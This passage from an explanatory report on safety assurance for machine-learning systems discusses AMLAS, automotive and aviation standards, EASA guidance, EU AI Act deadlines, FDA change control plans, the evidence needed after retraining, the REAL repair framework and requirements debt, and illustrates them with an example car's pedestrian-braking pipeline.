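The translation in stage 2 is the weakest step in the example. With a single combined score, a model can make up for missing more signs by locating the others more accurately. Paterson and colleagues say that one threshold is rarely enough for safety and that the team must show that a score of 0.90 satisfies all three original requirements, but the example doesn't include that calculation.

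The original requirements also count frames instead of signs. If testers average over all signs, a model that misses one sign in 20 in every frame could still reach 95 percent. At 30 frames a second, a limit of 1 percent permits a false stop sign detection every 3.3 seconds on average. Whether that is safe depends on how the car's decision software combines frames, which the example does not specify.

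The verification data in stage 5 are good for finding weaknesses, but hard cases are more common in them than on the road. A claim such as 6 misses in 100,000 encounters therefore also needs a sample that matches real driving.

AMLAS fits perception-based requirements best, because Paterson and colleagues developed it mainly for supervised learning. Other researchers have applied it to a learned requirement in the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and drugs for sepsis. The first two stages were the hardest in that case, because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe. The braking rule needs no AMLAS argument if it runs as ordinary code. The combination branch needs guidance for whole systems.

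Teams have also used AMLAS for a pedestrian emergency-braking system and a wildfire alert system. These cases show that engineers can apply the method, but not that it makes systems safer. Paterson and colleagues list as open questions how to define precise safety metrics, justify the data requirements, and check that the evidence stays valid once a system is in use.

### Three documents for road vehicles

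Three international documents cover most of the example car's safety case, each dealing with a different cause of danger. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken chip or a programming error. ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as intended but are not good enough for the situation. An engineer interviewed for Saeeda and Abraham's *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026) says it covers how the intended function can behave hazardously in adverse situations.

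The newest is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers AI in production vehicles and lists three causes of danger: insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which is less formal than a full international standard. ISO has listed the document for revision since February 2026.

The table applies these documents to failures of the example car.

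| What goes wrong | Category of the requirement | Where it mainly belongs |
|---|---|---|
| A memory fault blocks the braking command | Rule-based | ISO 26262 |
| The braking rule assumes a dry road | Rule-based | ISO 21448 |
| The camera model works as designed but misses a child in light fog | Perception-based | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 |
| A faulty chip corrupts the camera model's output | Perception-based | ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 |
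| The predictor gives a child running towards the road a probability of 0.1 | Learned | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 |

None of the three documents appears to classify requirements as perception-based, learned or rule-based, and the table shows that these categories don't match the documents one to one. For example, a rule can fail because of a fault or because somebody chose the wrong rule. A team therefore has to record each requirement's category, which determines the evidence needed, and the cause of each possible failure, which determines the document to follow.

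The boundary between the documents also falls within a single car, where a trained camera model feeds a conventional braking controller. In Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), a safety architect calls managing this boundary one of the hardest practical problems. He also reads ISO/PAS 8800 as requiring teams to show that the car enforces the limits of its operational design domain while driving. This is one engineer's opinion, but it matches the fog problem described earlier.

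### Runway alignment and European aviation guidance

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example from aviation, using a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown. DAL A is the strictest design assurance level, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. The US Federal Aviation Administration published the paper, but it does not represent the agency's policy.

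Three cameras each feed a neural network that estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle. A conventional flight management system compares the three estimates and sends commands to the autopilot. Paul and colleagues argue for the safety of the networks using three "overarching properties":

- **Intent:** the written description of the behaviour is what people want.
- **Correctness:** the system does what the description says, under foreseeable conditions.
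- **Innocuity:** anything in the system that the description does not call for causes no unacceptable harm.

Intent is close to validation, and correctness is close to verification. Innocuity is difficult to show for a neural network because engineers cannot usually trace parts of the network to particular requirements. Paul and colleagues therefore want each failure that the safety assessment identifies to have a requirement for handling it, either in the network's own component or in the equipment that receives its output. They acknowledge that it is hard to prove the list of failures complete.

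Their example requirements fit two of the three categories. The requirement that the network compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centreline is perception-based. It gives no permitted error, so no test could show that the network had violated it. The flight management system must announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for 10 cycles in a row. This requirement becomes rule-based once somebody defines how large a difference counts as disagreement.

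The disagreement rule would not detect a mistake that all three networks share. The study's main network, trained on simulated images from four lighting conditions, had an error score of 15.7 at night and between 2.7 and 3.7 in the other conditions. Three copies of this network, each with its own camera, might agree on a wrong answer in the dark. The score combines errors in distance and angle, so it doesn't show how far from the centreline the aircraft would end up.

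The data come from one simulated aircraft at one simulated airport, with a camera on the right wing. The proposed design also has cameras on the nose and left wing. The study is therefore useful as an example of an argument but provides little evidence about real landings.

Paul and colleagues suggest certifying the neural networks using the overarching properties, and conventional software and hardware using existing standards. This divides the aircraft by how engineers built each component rather than by the kind of requirement.

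Europe's current guidance is broader. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its 283-page concept paper on machine learning in March 2024, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. The paper covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work together with them.

Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the agency also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which cover the same two levels as well as supervised and unsupervised learning. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. Paul and colleagues also consider a version of their system with no human supervisor, which they place at Level 3, outside the scope of both documents.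 Neither document appears to use the three categories of requirement.

### Dates and duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of high-risk systems, including for data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Most of these duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

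The Act applies less directly to cars and aircraft, because the EU has to write the high-risk requirements into the separate approval rules for these products. EASA presents its proposal as a response to those requirements.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) turns the Act's duties into 11 groups of requirements, with checks for each. The checks are either controls, which examine processes and safeguards, or tests, which measure behaviour. For example, confirming that a system can hand over to a person is a control, and checking whether its confidence scores match its performance is a test.

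This division concerns how an assessor checks a requirement, so it differs from the three categories. For the example car, the control would show that a handover function exists, but not whether the driver is ready in time. Under these checks, each team also decides for itself what level of accuracy is sufficient.

### What a team must repeat after retraining

A safety case describes one version of a system. If engineers retrain the camera model, only some of the evidence remains valid.

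| Change | Recognition | Learned prediction | Braking rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| New camera model | Repeat the full test | Repeat the tests that use the camera model's output | Keep the proof if its assumptions still hold |
| New predictor | Keep the results if the camera model runs as fast as before | Repeat everything | Keep the proof if its assumptions still hold |
| New braking code | Keep the results on the same condition | Repeat the driving tests and ratings, because people may react differently | Write a new proof |
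| Same software, but also on country roads | Test in the new conditions | Collect new examples | Check every assumption about speed, slope and road surface |

In all four cases, the team also has to repeat tests of the complete car. For example, a new camera model with fewer misses may produce more false reports. The car would then stop needlessly more often, even though the braking rule still held.

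To repeat the recognition test, twenty test cars each driving eight hours a day would need about 16 days to cover the 2,500 hours calculated earlier. The same drives could supply the 30,000 encounters for the whole car. A manufacturer could therefore release a retrained camera model every month, but not every week.

Replaying recorded encounters through the new camera model is quicker, and it works because whether a person was there doesn't depend on which model was running. It works less well for a new predictor that changes how the car drives, since the recorded pedestrians might have responded differently to the new driving. The team also needs fresh recordings regularly, or developers will gradually fit the model to the old ones.

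Retraining can reduce a model's total misses while making it more dangerous for one group of pedestrians. In the earlier imaginary test of a million encounters, the camera model missed 39 people, including 7 adults by day and 20 children at night. Suppose a retrained model misses only 1 adult by day but 25 children at night. The total falls to 38, while the miss rate for children at night rises from 100 to 125 per 100,000. Each group therefore needs its own limit, which improvements for other groups cannot offset. One engineer told Saeeda and Abraham that a regression is acceptable if a gain elsewhere justifies it, which may be reasonable for comfort but not for pedestrian safety.

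### When the old proof still stands

Retraining a model does not affect the mathematics of a proof about an unchanged enforcement layer. But the proof supports the safety case only while four things remain true:

- The layer's code and computer are the same, and the new model does not delay the layer by using more processing time.
- Every signal means what it meant before and arrives as quickly.
- The physical assumptions, such as braking at 8 m/s², still describe the car and the road.
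- The rule still covers the situations that the car will meet.

Engineers can easily overlook a change in what a signal means. Suppose the old camera model reported the distance from the front bumper to the crossing, and the new one reports it from the camera, which is 1.5 metres further back. At a reading of 19 metres, the bumper is 17.5 metres from the crossing. The layer applies its rule correctly, but the car still stops 1.5 metres too far forward. An automatic interface check could find this mistake before release by comparing both models' outputs for the same objects.

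Evidence can also go out of date when nobody changes the software. Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring, which checks performance during use, from offline monitoring, which looks for reasons why the requirements no longer suit the situation. They mention an AI system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. After its introduction, the team identified a hazard missing from the original analysis. The system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, and a test that only counted correct diagnoses would score this as a success.

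### Agreeing on changes before they happen

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows medical device manufacturers to plan for some retraining in advance, through what it calls a predetermined change control plan. Its current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), which followed a December 2024 version that the FDA labelled nonbinding.

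A predetermined change control plan has three parts: the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan for AI-enabled device software functions*). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. Some other changes still need a new application, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*.

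Suppose a hospital program looks for strokes in brain scans. Its plan for changes might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the program still finds at least 95 percent of strokes in a fresh test set. The plan would not cover extending the program to brain tumours.

Such a plan suits perception-based requirements, because the manufacturer can fix the measure and the limit beforehand. For a learned requirement, the manufacturer would also have to specify which experts will judge the new version and how. The limit should be absolute, because if each update could be half a percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could reduce the detection rate from 95 to 90 percent without breaking the plan.

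### Deciding what to repair

Failures in use or in testing are a common reason for change, and the team then has to decide what is wrong. The framework that Bennaceur and colleagues tested in a driving simulator, called REAL, starts by asking whether the failure happened in a situation that the system is supposed to handle. In the notation used earlier, a failure is valid if

D(θ), S ⊭ R and Φ(D(θ)) = true

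Here θ describes one scenario, such as a child crossing in fog, and ⊭ means that the requirement does not follow. Φ checks that the scenario is physically plausible and within the operational design domain. If the scenario does not pass this check, the failure is "spurious" and shows only that the scenario broke an assumption. Bennaceur and colleagues counted failures at the simulator's 50 percent fog setting as valid because a car could plausibly encounter such fog. A team should write this check before testing, because otherwise it could dismiss an embarrassing failure by ruling out the scenario afterwards.

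When a failure is valid, engineers group it with similar cases, identify the obstacle behind them, and choose whether to repair the data, the model, the rest of the system or the requirement. Bennaceur and colleagues tried five repairs on a simulated car that, before the repairs, hit every child in the failing scenarios.

| Repair | What they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A larger version of the detector | Its accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked late at short distances |
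| Data | Training on 1,000 labelled examples of simulated children | No collisions with children in normal weather, and successful braking in all runs with fog |
| Data | Training on 50 labelled failures | Almost no improvement |
| System | Gradual braking from 30 percent confidence, full braking above 85 percent | The car hit children in 2 of 25 runs, or 8 percent |
| Requirement | Explicit limits for visibility, delay and confidence | No measured result |

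Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the late braking to the larger model's slower processing. But the larger model took only 1.6 milliseconds longer per image. A car at 50 km/h travels about 2 centimetres in that time, so something else probably contributed.

They conclude that the car needed coordinated repairs at several levels. Their figures don't show this, since the 8 percent comes from the braking change alone, and training on 1,000 examples eliminated the collisions without that change. They acknowledge that the experiment cannot separate the benefit of REAL from that of the repairs.

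The samples are also small. With 2 collisions in 25 runs, the true collision rate could be as high as 23 percent at 95 percent confidence. The original fog experiment had only five runs for each type of pedestrian. If the repeat had the same number and all five succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as 45 percent. The training examples came from the same simulator as the tests, so the improvement may not carry over to real children.

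Braking at 30 percent confidence should also increase needless braking, which was one of the original system's two main faults. Bennaceur and colleagues give no figure for needless braking after this repair. They grouped the failures by hand, and no drivers, pedestrians or working engineers helped choose the repairs.

Even so, REAL would help a team maintain its safety case, because the level of the repair determines which evidence the team has to renew. Retraining on more images of children means repeating the recognition test. Changing the system to brake gradually requires a new proof and new tests of how other drivers react. If a requirement changes, the people who accepted the old one have to agree to the new one.

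### Requirements that lag behind the system

Teams do not always renew the requirements when they change the software. Saeeda and Abraham call the resulting backlog requirements debt, meaning requirements that have become outdated, incomplete or inconsistent and that somebody will have to correct later. They interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers in 2025, mostly about the Swedish car industry, and identified several forms of it:

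- **Semantic drift:** the written requirement no longer describes what the retrained model does.
- **Validation backlog:** software updates arrive faster than the team can test them.
- **Calibration debt:** engineers replace a sensor but do not adjust everything that uses its data.
- **Assurance lag:** the safety analysis still describes an earlier design or an earlier version of a standard.

In the example car, semantic drift could begin when an improved camera model also recognises people on electric scooters and the braking controller starts to rely on those detections. If the requirement still mentions only pedestrians and wheelchair users, nobody has to test how often the model misses scooter riders. A later version could become worse at recognising them and still pass every test.

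The study does not measure how common such debt is or whether it has caused accidents. The interview questions were about changing requirements, and Saeeda and Abraham developed the categories of debt from the answers. Most of the published quotations describe new technology, and few describe a requirement that somebody failed to update. For example, the study supports its point about outdated verification with a remark that computing will move to quantum machines. The mechanisms are plausible, but comparing requirements with software versions in real projects would provide stronger evidence.

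Saeeda and Abraham recommend a debt register, a list of outstanding tests and gaps in compliance. For the example car, each entry could include the requirement, the software version that made it outdated, and the branch of the safety case that depends on it. The manufacturer could then refuse to release an update while any entry affects a safety claim. The register would not reveal mismatches nobody has noticed, so somebody also has to regularly compare the written requirements with what the current model does.
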